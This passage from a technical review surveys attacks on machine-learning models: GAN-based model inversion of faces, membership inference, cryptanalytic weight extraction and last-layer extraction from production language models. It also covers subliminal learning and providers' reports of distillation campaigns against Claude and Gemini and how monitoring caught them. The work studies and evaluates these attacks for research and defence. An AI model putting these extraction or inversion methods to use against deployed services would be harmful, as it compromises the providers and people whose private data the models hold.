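In model extraction, queries serve only to train the surrogate, so they need not make sense to people. Jumbled words and overlapping coloured shapes both worked surprisingly well. But when an attacker inverts a model by searching for an input that the model assigns to a given class, the last query is the result. Someone who wants to know what a person in the training data looks like gains nothing from a noise image that the target confidently labels with that person's name. The attacker needs images that still look like faces at the end of the search, and usually gets them from a generator. *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) still describes searching a generator trained on public data as the framework that modern attacks follow.

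### From pixels to codes

The earliest inversion attacks needed no generator because they had so few possibilities to check. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, trace them to a 2014 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues on a linear model that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knew the model's output for a patient and some of the patient's other attributes, and picked the genetic marker that fitted them best. An image has far too many possible values for this approach. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues instead started from an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class. Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability that the target gives class y on image x. The attacker looks for

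$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; p_y(x)$$

This search recovered blurry greyscale faces from shallow networks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks* that on deep networks it ends in meaningless images that score highly. Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm (2019) show examples in *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks*, from a two-layer network trained on pictures of clothing. The images that the network classifies with high confidence as trousers, trainers and bags look like static.

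The attacks failed because the target accepts far more images than anyone would recognise, and nothing in the objective favours the recognisable ones. Too few queries cannot explain the failure, since these were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the target's weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, changed what the attacker searches. Their attack, GMI, first trains a GAN on public images of the same general kind, such as faces of other people. It then searches the GAN's latent space for the code z whose image G(z) the target is most likely to assign to class y:

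$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; p_y(G(z))$$

GMI also penalises images that the GAN's discriminator scores as unrealistic. Both GMI and pixel search are white-box attacks, so comparing them isolates the effect of the generator.

Zhang and colleagues scored the attack with an evaluation model, a separate network they trained to recognise the people in the target's training data. A reconstruction succeeds if the evaluation model identifies it as the right person. On three face classifiers, each with 1,000 identities, GMI succeeded for 28%, 44% and 46% of its reconstructions. Pixel search scored 0% on all three, even though the target classifiers classified its images as the intended people.

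Pixel search did less badly on handwritten digits with five classes, where it scored 40% and GMI scored 80%. On chest X-rays with seven classes, pixel search scored 14%, no better than guessing, and GMI scored 71%. As in extraction, an attacker can succeed without a generator only on the easiest images.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, offer a geometric explanation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, lists how much each pixel should change. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top \nabla_x L$, where the matrix J describes how each number in the code affects each pixel. A small step in the code therefore changes the image by approximately

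$$-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L$$

where η is the step size. Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ discards every part of the gradient that would take the image away from what the generator can produce. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient survives, and in ordinary classifiers it was only slightly more than for a random vector. Most of what the target "wants" changed in a picture is noise, and a pixel search follows all of it.

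### The price of a direction

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the gradient, but can estimate it from queries, as DFME does. Suppose the input consists of d numbers and the attacker measures the slope along N random directions, all at right angles to one another. The estimate is the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, and its angle φ to the true gradient satisfies, on average,

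$$\cos^2\varphi = \frac{N}{d}$$

A 64-by-64 colour image, the size used in many of these experiments, has 12,288 pixel values. A latent code for StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, has 512. To estimate the gradient to within about 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5), the attacker needs a quarter as many directions as there are values, which is 3,072 for the pixels and 128 for the code. GMI runs five searches of 1,500 steps for each face. At one query per direction, that would take about 23 million queries in pixel space and just under a million in latent space.

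Practical attacks use fewer queries and accept less accurate gradient estimates, but the estimates are still more accurate for the code than for the image. With 32 directions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.25 for a code of 512 numbers and 0.05 for an image of 12,288.

Small changes rarely alter a hard label, so Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, use larger ones. Their attack, BREP-MI, works as follows:

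1. Draw random codes until the target assigns one of the resulting images to the chosen person.
2. Query 32 random points on a sphere around that code.
3. If some of the points get a different label, average their directions and move the code the opposite way.
4. If all 32 get the right label, enlarge the sphere by 30% and repeat.

The code gradually moves away from the decision boundary, towards the middle of the region that the target assigns to that person. Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a linear target, the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. Their bound on the error contains the factor (d − 1)², which is about 580 times larger for 12,288 pixels than for 512 code values. This is a worst-case bound, so the real difference in error may be much smaller. For deep networks, the bound also gets worse again once the sphere is too large.

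The attack first needs a starting point, an image that the model classifies as the target identity, and a generator can help find one. If a generator's faces were spread evenly over 1,000 identities, this would take about 1,000 draws. Random pixels tend to fall into a few classes, so a search from pixel noise might never find a starting point for most identities.

### Search with only the target's answers

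Three attacks search latent space without access to the target's weights. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes the black-box version of MIRROR (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) as a genetic search. The search uses the target's confidence to decide which latent codes to keep. BREP-MI needs only hard labels. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLB-MI, which trains an agent by trial and error to propose codes. It rewards the agent when the target becomes more confident in the chosen person and less confident in everyone else.

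Han and colleagues compared all three on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They included LB-MI, which trains an inversion model on public images instead of using a GAN, and KED-MI, a strong white-box attack. The table gives attack accuracy, as judged by an evaluation model, for three target networks:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
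| LB-MI (no GAN) | Confidence vectors | 7.5% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| MIRROR | Confidence vectors | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| BREP-MI | Hard labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| RLB-MI | Confidence vectors | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| KED-MI | Weights | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |

An attacker with a GAN and hard labels did far better than one with confidence vectors and no GAN. Kahla and colleagues found an even wider gap on CelebA, with BREP-MI at 75.7% and LB-MI at 1.7%.

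LB-MI is a rather weak baseline, though. To get a typical picture of someone, the attacker gives the inversion model a vector with 100% for that person and 0% for everyone else, which may be quite unlike the vectors it was trained on. LB-MI also isn't a random search, since it uses the same kind of public photographs as the GANs. Neither paper ran a black-box search over pixels. The best evidence that such a search would fail is still the white-box result of Zhang and colleagues, in which a pixel search failed even with exact gradients.

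BREP-MI needs between 10,000 and 16,000 queries to reconstruct each identity. RLB-MI trains its agent for 40,000 episodes per identity, and with the settings Han and colleagues used, each episode produces one new image to query. Reconstructing all 1,000 identities would take 10 to 16 million queries with BREP-MI and about 40 million with RLB-MI, which is similar to the number DFME needs to extract a whole classifier. RLB-MI's larger query budget may explain part of its lead over BREP-MI.

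*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) reports an attack that uses a different learning algorithm and fewer queries, reaching 79.7% on CelebA with 20,000. This result needs a lot of caution. The paper gives 40,000 episodes elsewhere, assigns the 79.7% to VGG16 in one place and to face.evoLVe in another, and names no evaluation model. If the target judged its own reconstructions, the figure would be weak evidence of success, because pixel search also succeeds by that standard. One column of results for MIRROR appears to repeat the figures that Kahla and colleagues published for LB-MI. The paper's listed budget of 100,000 queries for MIRROR is also doubtful, because the paper describes MIRROR as a different kind of algorithm.

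*Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) changes what the search produces. It trains two agents to find the mean and spread of a distribution of codes, so that the attacker can generate several pictures of the same person. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses no search. The attacker uses the target to label public images, trains a diffusion model on the labelled images, and then uses it to generate images of the class they want. This takes one query per public image, however many classes the attacker reconstructs.

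### Whose face is it?

A GAN trained on faces produces convincing faces whether or not the attacker queries the target model. A sceptic could therefore argue that the faces come from the generator alone and that the attack reveals nothing private.

The experiment by Basu and colleagues is open to this objection. Their GAN produced recognisable clothes where pixel search had produced static, but they had trained it on the complete data set, including the classes they were attacking. The generator could already produce images of those classes, so the target's responses could reveal only which of them it had learned to classify.

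The face experiments are better protected because the GAN's training images show different people from the target's, so the evaluation model tests identity rather than realism. A realistic face of no particular person should pass about once in 1,000 tries. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using the generator without the target, and its faces scored 0% on all three classifiers. When they gave the attacker a private photograph with the middle of the face covered, the generator and the visible part of the photograph were enough to score 34% without the target. With the target's guidance, the score rose to between 78% and 82%.

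BREP-MI gives a more gradual version of the same test. Kahla and colleagues recorded the accuracy each time the sphere reached a new size, and every one of the 300 people they attacked got at least as far as the last row here. The query counts multiply their average number of iterations by 32 queries each:

| Radius of sphere | Approximate queries | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1,200 | 23.0% |
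| 3.38 | 3,300 | 45.0% |
| 5.71 | 7,400 | 63.7% |
| 7.43 | 10,800 | 71.7% |

The generator is the same throughout, so the improvement of almost 49 points must come from the target's answers.

A human may not recognise all of that improvement. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) ran evaluation models on reconstructions that did not look like the right person. The models accepted between 74% and 98% of them as matches. When Ho and colleagues paired ordinary photographs of other people with randomly chosen names, the same models accepted less than 1%. The failed reconstructions evidently contained patterns that caused both the target model and the evaluation model to misidentify them.

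This can happen because the two networks learn the same task from the same photographs, so they make some of the same errors even when their architectures differ. Ho and colleagues propose using a general multimodal language model as the judge because it was not trained on that task. Using it, they found high false-positive rates across 27 attack set-ups.

The attack accuracies above are therefore probably too high as measures of how many faces leaked. However, Ho and colleagues measured how often an evaluation model accepts a failed reconstruction, and we cannot work out from that rate alone how many successes are false. Their detailed tests also used white-box attacks, and it is unclear whether a cruder black-box search picks up as many misleading patterns. The advantage over pixel search remains, since pixel search scored 0% even under this lenient evaluation, but it is weaker because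 some of GMI's 46% may be faces that only a neural network would recognise.

Han and colleagues saw a related problem when they ran RLB-MI for longer. On PubFig83, a smaller dataset with 50 private identities, accuracy peaked at about 25,000 episodes and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting. An attacker without an evaluation model wouldn't notice the drop, because the target's confidence can keep rising while the reconstructed image gets worse.

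### When the generator fits badly

In most of these experiments, the attacker's public photographs come from the same collection as the private ones, with similar cropping and lighting, which helps the attacker. When Han and colleagues replaced the attacker's CelebA photographs with FFHQ, a set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, accuracy on CelebA fell from 79.3% to 43.3% for RLB-MI, from 72.1% to 41.0% for BREP-MI, and from 53.0% to 26.6% for MIRROR.

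The mismatch does not always hurt. When Kahla and colleagues switched to FFHQ, BREP-MI's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% on PubFig83, where the original public set had shown only 33 people. A varied set of the wrong photographs can be better than a narrow set of the right ones. (Han and colleagues found a small drop on PubFig83 instead, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.)

A better generator can recover much of the loss. Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024), in *Breaking the Black-Box*, searched the latent codes of an existing StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, using a standard evolutionary algorithm and the target's confidence vectors. The attack reached 77.9% accuracy on CelebA, compared with 32.8% when they used an older type of GAN. With a StyleGAN2 trained on MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, accuracy was 24.4% on CelebA and 59.2% on FaceScrub, another set of celebrity faces. They do not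 give a query count for these results.

An attack can sometimes reconstruct a class that its generator was not trained on. Kahla and colleagues trained a GAN only on the digits 5 to 9 and attacked a classifier of the digits 0 to 4. BREP-MI still succeeded for four of the five digits. Its first image for "0" looked like a 6 and gradually lost its tail during the search. The first images for "2" and "3" were noise, and the search recovered the 3 but not the 2.

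Even a well-matched generator helps only as long as the search stays among codes that produce realistic images. In StyleGAN2, a mapping network turns the 512-number code z into a set of style vectors w, and a synthesis network turns w into a picture. When Liu and colleagues searched w directly, accuracy on CelebA fell from 77.9% to 0.03%. The mapping network normally produces only combinations of styles that belong together. A search that bypasses it can reach combinations that no face has, and it finds meaningless high-scoring images like those from a pixel search.

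This test changed two things at once, because w contains 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers, which also makes it harder to search. Still, the pictures became much less realistic by a standard statistical measure, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. White-box attacks can successfully search deeper inside the generator, but they also need safeguards. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) limits how far the search may move the generator's internal features, to keep the generator from producing unrealistic images.

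### Making up records for membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker needs a generator only to supply training data for shadow models. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017) and proposed getting that data from the target model by hill climbing.

The attacker picks a class and starts with a random record. At each step, they change a few randomly chosen features and query the target. If the target's confidence in the class is at least as high as before, they keep the change. After several rejected changes in a row, they change fewer features at a time. Once the confidence is high enough, the record becomes a candidate for the shadow models' training data, and the attacker starts another.

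This is the pixel search again, without gradients and on much simpler inputs. Shokri and colleagues tested it on shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features, each for one product, and 100 classes of shopper. They compared the synthesised records with real ones, and with records in which they drew each feature independently at its real-world frequency:

| Shadow models' training data | Precision | Members found |
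|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Hill climbing | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Independent features, real frequencies | 79.5% | 99.1% |

Precision is the share of records labelled as members that really were members, and guessing would give 50%. Hill climbing produced fewer false positives but missed nearly half the members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 73% for hill climbing and 87% for random records with independent features. The random records were thus better on average, although they were realistic only in how often each product sells. An attacker who cares most about avoiding false positives might still prefer hill climbing, which wrongly labelled about 6% of non-members, compared with 26% for the random records.

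Hill climbing also failed almost completely for a few classes with very few training records, probably because the target model had learned too little about them.

Shokri and colleagues doubted that their method would work for high-resolution images and complex classification tasks, because the attacker must explore the possible inputs efficiently. The later inversion experiments also suggest that even an attacker who found high-confidence images could end up training the shadow models on images that look like static. A pretrained generator avoids both problems. Ye and colleagues used one, but their scores with a single shadow model were close to chance.

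## Mathematical results under which random queries suffice

An attacker who recovers the target's parameters exactly has a copy that matches the target on every input, realistic or not. The queries then only need to determine the parameters, and random queries often do this very well. There are mathematical results establishing this for some targets, but each depends on assumptions that most targets in the earlier experiments do not meet.

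### One equation per answer

A logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the input x by a weight, adds up the results and a bias b, and converts the total, called the logit, into a probability p. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that an attacker who sees the probability can undo the last step:

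$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

Each confidence value therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. If the equations are linearly independent, d + 1 confidence values are enough to recover all the unknowns.

Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. The attacker sends (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 1), and the target returns 62.246%, 99.593% and 37.754%. The logits are 0.5, 5.5 and −0.5, so

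$$w_1+2w_2+b=0.5,\qquad 3w_1+w_2+b=5.5,\qquad w_2+b=-0.5$$

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives 3w₁ = 6, so w₁ = 2. Subtracting the third from the first gives w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = −1, and the third equation then gives b = 0.5. Any three points would have worked unless they lay on one line, which random points almost never do.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on several data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

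Realistic queries can be worse than random ones for recovering a model's parameters. If a corner pixel is 0 in every realistic picture of a digit, its weight drops out of every equation and the attacker cannot find it. A random image gives the pixel a nonzero value, which keeps the weight in the equation. The missing weight doesn't affect the model's output on realistic pictures, so it matters only to an attacker who wants every parameter.

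The method extends to small neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit the copy by gradient descent, much as with any other surrogate. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, a copy fitted to 1,112 queries agreed with the target on 98.2% of real test records and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, agreement exceeded 99.9% on both. At that rate, copying a network with 11 million weights would take 55 million queries, and gradient descent might still converge to the wrong weights.

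Random queries can also support model inversion. Tramèr and colleagues copied a simple face classifier for 40 people with about 41,000 queries, then used the copy's weights to reconstruct the faces. The reconstructions looked the same as those made with the target's true weights. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the target directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a kernel logistic regression, which computes its answer by comparing the input with stored training examples. An attacker can treat those examples as additional unknowns to solve for. For a model that stored 20 small images of digits, they started from random values, fitted 1,490 unknowns to 50,000 equations, and obtained images that clearly resembled individual training images. The attack needed no generator to produce digit-like images, because the training images were part of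 the model's formula.

Like DFME, these attacks need probabilities more precise than whole percentages. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some models when they had only hard labels.

Above all, the attacker has to fit the right type of formula. If the target's logit follows a curve and the attacker fits a straight line, the best line depends on where the queries lie. A line fitted to random inputs may be badly wrong on real ones, so the attacker needs realistic queries.

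### Finding where neurons switch on

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function of its input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to recover networks almost exactly, treating the weights like a cipher's secret key.

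The attacker picks a random line through the input space and measures the slope of the output at two points on it. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches on or off between those points. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval to isolate a single switching point.

The attacker then measures how the slope in each input direction changes across this point. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so its contribution cancels out. Suppose one neuron contributes 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) to the output. When it switches on, the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by −3 in the x₂ direction, so its weights must be in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker doesn't need the overall size of the weights, because the next layer can compensate for it. They do need a separate test to find the sign, because they cannot yet tell on which side of the point the neuron is active.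 Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and move on to the second.

Unlike Baum and Lang, Carlini and colleagues needed no starting examples. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters using about 3 million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 parts in 100 million. Extracting a deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

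Such accuracy requires the target to calculate with 64-bit numbers and return its full numerical output. Measuring a change in slope means comparing nearly identical inputs, which leaves an error of about one in a million in the first layer's weights. That error grows to about one in 10,000 in the second layer and can make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues therefore used further queries to refine each layer before moving to the next. An image service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would not allow the nearly identical inputs these measurements need.

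Finding the signs was the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. When a layer had more neurons than inputs, the attacker had to try every combination of signs, about a million for 20 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a polynomial-time method.

### The same attack with hard labels

With hard labels, the attacker cannot measure slopes, because the output changes only at the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can locate the boundary, measure the directions of the two pieces that meet at a bend, and work out the neuron's weights from many such bends.

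Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) trace the development of this attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The first version, in 2024, took exponential time to find the signs, and a polynomial-time method followed in 2025. But the 2025 method's sign test was so demanding that the researchers had tried it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internals. Ito and colleagues instead get the signs from bends the attacker has already measured, with no further queries. Their method got 506 of 510 signs right on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

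They then ran the complete attack, using only hard labels, on trained networks. These were much smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and classified handwritten digits or clothing.

Two other papers from 2026 improve individual steps. *Normal Alignment* also recovers the signs without an exponential search. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* sorts bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Progress has been fast, but all these target networks are tiny by current standards.

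The copies made by Ito and colleagues agreed with their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. These inputs are noise, so this figure does not measure how well the copies classify real digits. The attack also missed "dead" and "almost-dead" neurons, which never or rarely switch on. A neuron that stays off for noise could still matter a great deal for real images, like the imagined wheel detector in the theory section.

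Exact recovery with random queries therefore requires the search to cross the switching point of every neuron that matters. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that this becomes exponentially harder with depth for neurons that are almost always on, so the attack does not always run in polynomial time. It proposes inferring the missing weights from the next layer, a method Ito and colleagues also use. Where that fails, realistic inputs might switch neurons that random lines miss, but none of these papers tests this.

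### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why these attacks do not work on commercial language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to an input. The models are also far larger, contain components other than ReLU layers, and return low-precision outputs. But their last layer is linear, which allowed a more limited attack.

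To choose the next token, a language model first computes its hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. h is typically a few thousand, and l is tens of thousands or more. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five logits would lie in the same plane, so the third list the attacker collected would be a linear combination of the first two.

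In general, let the columns of H be the hidden states for n prompts and the columns of Q the resulting logits. Then

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank, which is the number of independent directions in the data, equals h if the hidden states and the columns of W each span all h dimensions. An attacker can therefore send more than h random prompts and count the independent directions in the answers. Rounding errors add many weak extra directions, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the strength of the directions.

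Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. For five of them, the measured width was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and on closer examination found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but users could raise the logit of any token they chose. The attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, compare them with a fifth reference token, and subtract the amount added. Repeating this revealed all the logits, up to a constant that does not affect the probabilities.

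With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found that the models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They extracted the whole last layer of both for less than $20. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the last layers would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it.

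Even for ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues recovered W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement from the 2024 paper that narrows this to an unknown rotation or reflection. The refinement uses the fact that the model's final normalisation step places all hidden states on a sphere. The attack did not recover any earlier layers, and they saw no obvious way to extend it to do so. The last layer alone cannot answer prompts, so the attack is far from producing a working copy of the model.

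OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defences that included barring users from adjusting logits and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

Random prompts suffice here because they just need to produce varied hidden states, so the content of the model's answers doesn't matter. They suffice only if the service reveals logits, directly or indirectly. If it returns only text, the attacker has to train a surrogate model on the replies, so the prompts have to elicit replies that are useful for training it.

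### Learning from a shared starting point

Random queries can also work without recovering any parameters if the surrogate starts from the same weights the target had before training. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Researchers studying it call the target the teacher and the surrogate the student.

Their experiment with handwritten digits, repeated in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), used a network with 13 outputs, of which ten were scores for the digits and three had no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten scores. The student started with the same initial weights and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on 60,000 images of uniform noise. Although it never saw a digit, a label or a digit score in training, it classified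 real digits with 55.3% average accuracy over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

A theorem of Cloud and colleagues explains the first step of this process. Let θ₀ be the shared initial weights and Δ the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J describe how each visible output on a query changes with each weight, at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

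$$s=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If both steps are small and the teacher's was a gradient step that reduced its error on digits, the student's step also reduces that error or leaves it unchanged. The queries affect only J, so the inequality holds for any queries, including noise and photographs.

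The theorem does not cover a whole training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that more training makes the teacher easier to distinguish from the starting point, but can also move it so far away that the student's later steps no longer point towards it. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that would best reduce its error on digits, but on average 78% of them had a small component in that direction. When they removed this component from each step, the student matched the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism keeps operating over many steps.

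In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a smaller digit classifier and found that the effect disappeared without shared initial weights. Accuracy was 75.2% with the same initial weights and 9.5% with different ones. The calculation assumes that the two networks are close enough for J to describe both. Networks with different random weights are far apart, and the same weight may have a different function in each. Roberts and colleagues could copy digit classifiers from noise because they trained their surrogate on the digit scores themselves.

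Li and colleagues also found that the student learned more from random noise than from real images of digits. They suggest this is because noise varies in every direction and so affects more of the network's weights than digits do. However, the outputs the student was matching had nothing to do with digits.

The role of the initial weights is less clear for language models. In the usual experiment, a teacher that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists picks up the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that the two models must share their initial weights, because the preference affects the numbers through accidental connections that another model would lack. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the preference can also pass between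 pretrained models with different initial weights, training data or architectures.

The effect was usually much weaker when the teacher and student came from different models. When both came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes transfer between separately trained models to similarities in how their last layers represent words, which develop because the models learn from similar text.

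An attacker normally cannot know a private network's random starting weights. But if the owner fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can start from the same weights. The theorem then applies to the first small training step, even with random queries. It guarantees only that this step will not move the surrogate away from the target, so the attacker may still need realistic queries to get a surrogate that performs well.

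## Evidence from deployed services and query monitoring

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who attacked models they had trained themselves. Since February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have described large-scale attempts to copy their commercial language models. They call these distillation attacks, because the attacker trains a model on the target's replies. Their accounts show that providers monitor their traffic, but do not compare random queries with generated ones. Monitoring affects that comparison because an attacker learns almost nothing from a query that the provider rejects.

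### Attacks that providers have reported

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes frequent attempts by companies and researchers around the world to copy the abilities of Gemini, Google's language model. One attacker sent more than 100,000 prompts covering many kinds of tasks, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, which Gemini normally shows only in summary.

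On 12 February, the day Google published this, OpenAI sent a US congressional committee a memo about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). According to a Reuters story in The News International, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically.

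Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has given the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger. The daily averages here assume that each campaign lasted for the whole period:

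| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million prompts a day. At that rate, it would take about a week to send the 20 million queries DFME needed to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Millions of queries are evidently feasible for a large company, though they may be unrealistic for a lone attacker.

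However, some of these exchanges were not queries in the sense of the earlier experiments. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed its replies back. In most of its exchanges, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up outputs that Zhipu had already collected.

### Where these attackers got their queries

The attackers mostly wanted Claude's ability to code, reason and use software tools. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. The prompt does not look suspicious by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

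Many of the queries came from real people. Xiaomi took its customers' conversations with its own models and replayed them through Claude, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Other queries were synthetic, and the target, Claude, wrote some of them. Xiaomi had Claude generate both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and Zhipu had Claude write training tasks.

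As Anthropic describes them, none of these campaigns relied on random words. This fits the view that natural queries are more useful, but it is weak evidence. A company training a chatbot needs good replies to realistic requests, so a reply to jumbled words would be poor training material even if it revealed a lot about the target's weights. These companies also had plenty of real requests from their own customers, so we can't infer much from their choices about what works for an attacker with no data.

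### Limits of the companies' accounts

Providers can count only the attacks they detect. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, sometimes with help from industry partners. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These are plausible grounds for attribution, but outsiders cannot check the records.

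The accounts also don't measure how well the attacks worked. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Without the copies' scores or their agreement with Claude, readers can't tell from the number of exchanges how much usable information each exchange provided.

The providers have interests of their own. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it argued in February that the attacks strengthen the case for US controls on exports of advanced chips. Reuters reported that Anthropic sent a letter in June accusing Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Fortune (2026) wrote that the accusation had revived interest in tighter export controls, including a bill to restrict foreign access to US technology through cloud services.

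DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to accusations that Moonshot had used US models to build its Kimi K3 model. The ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

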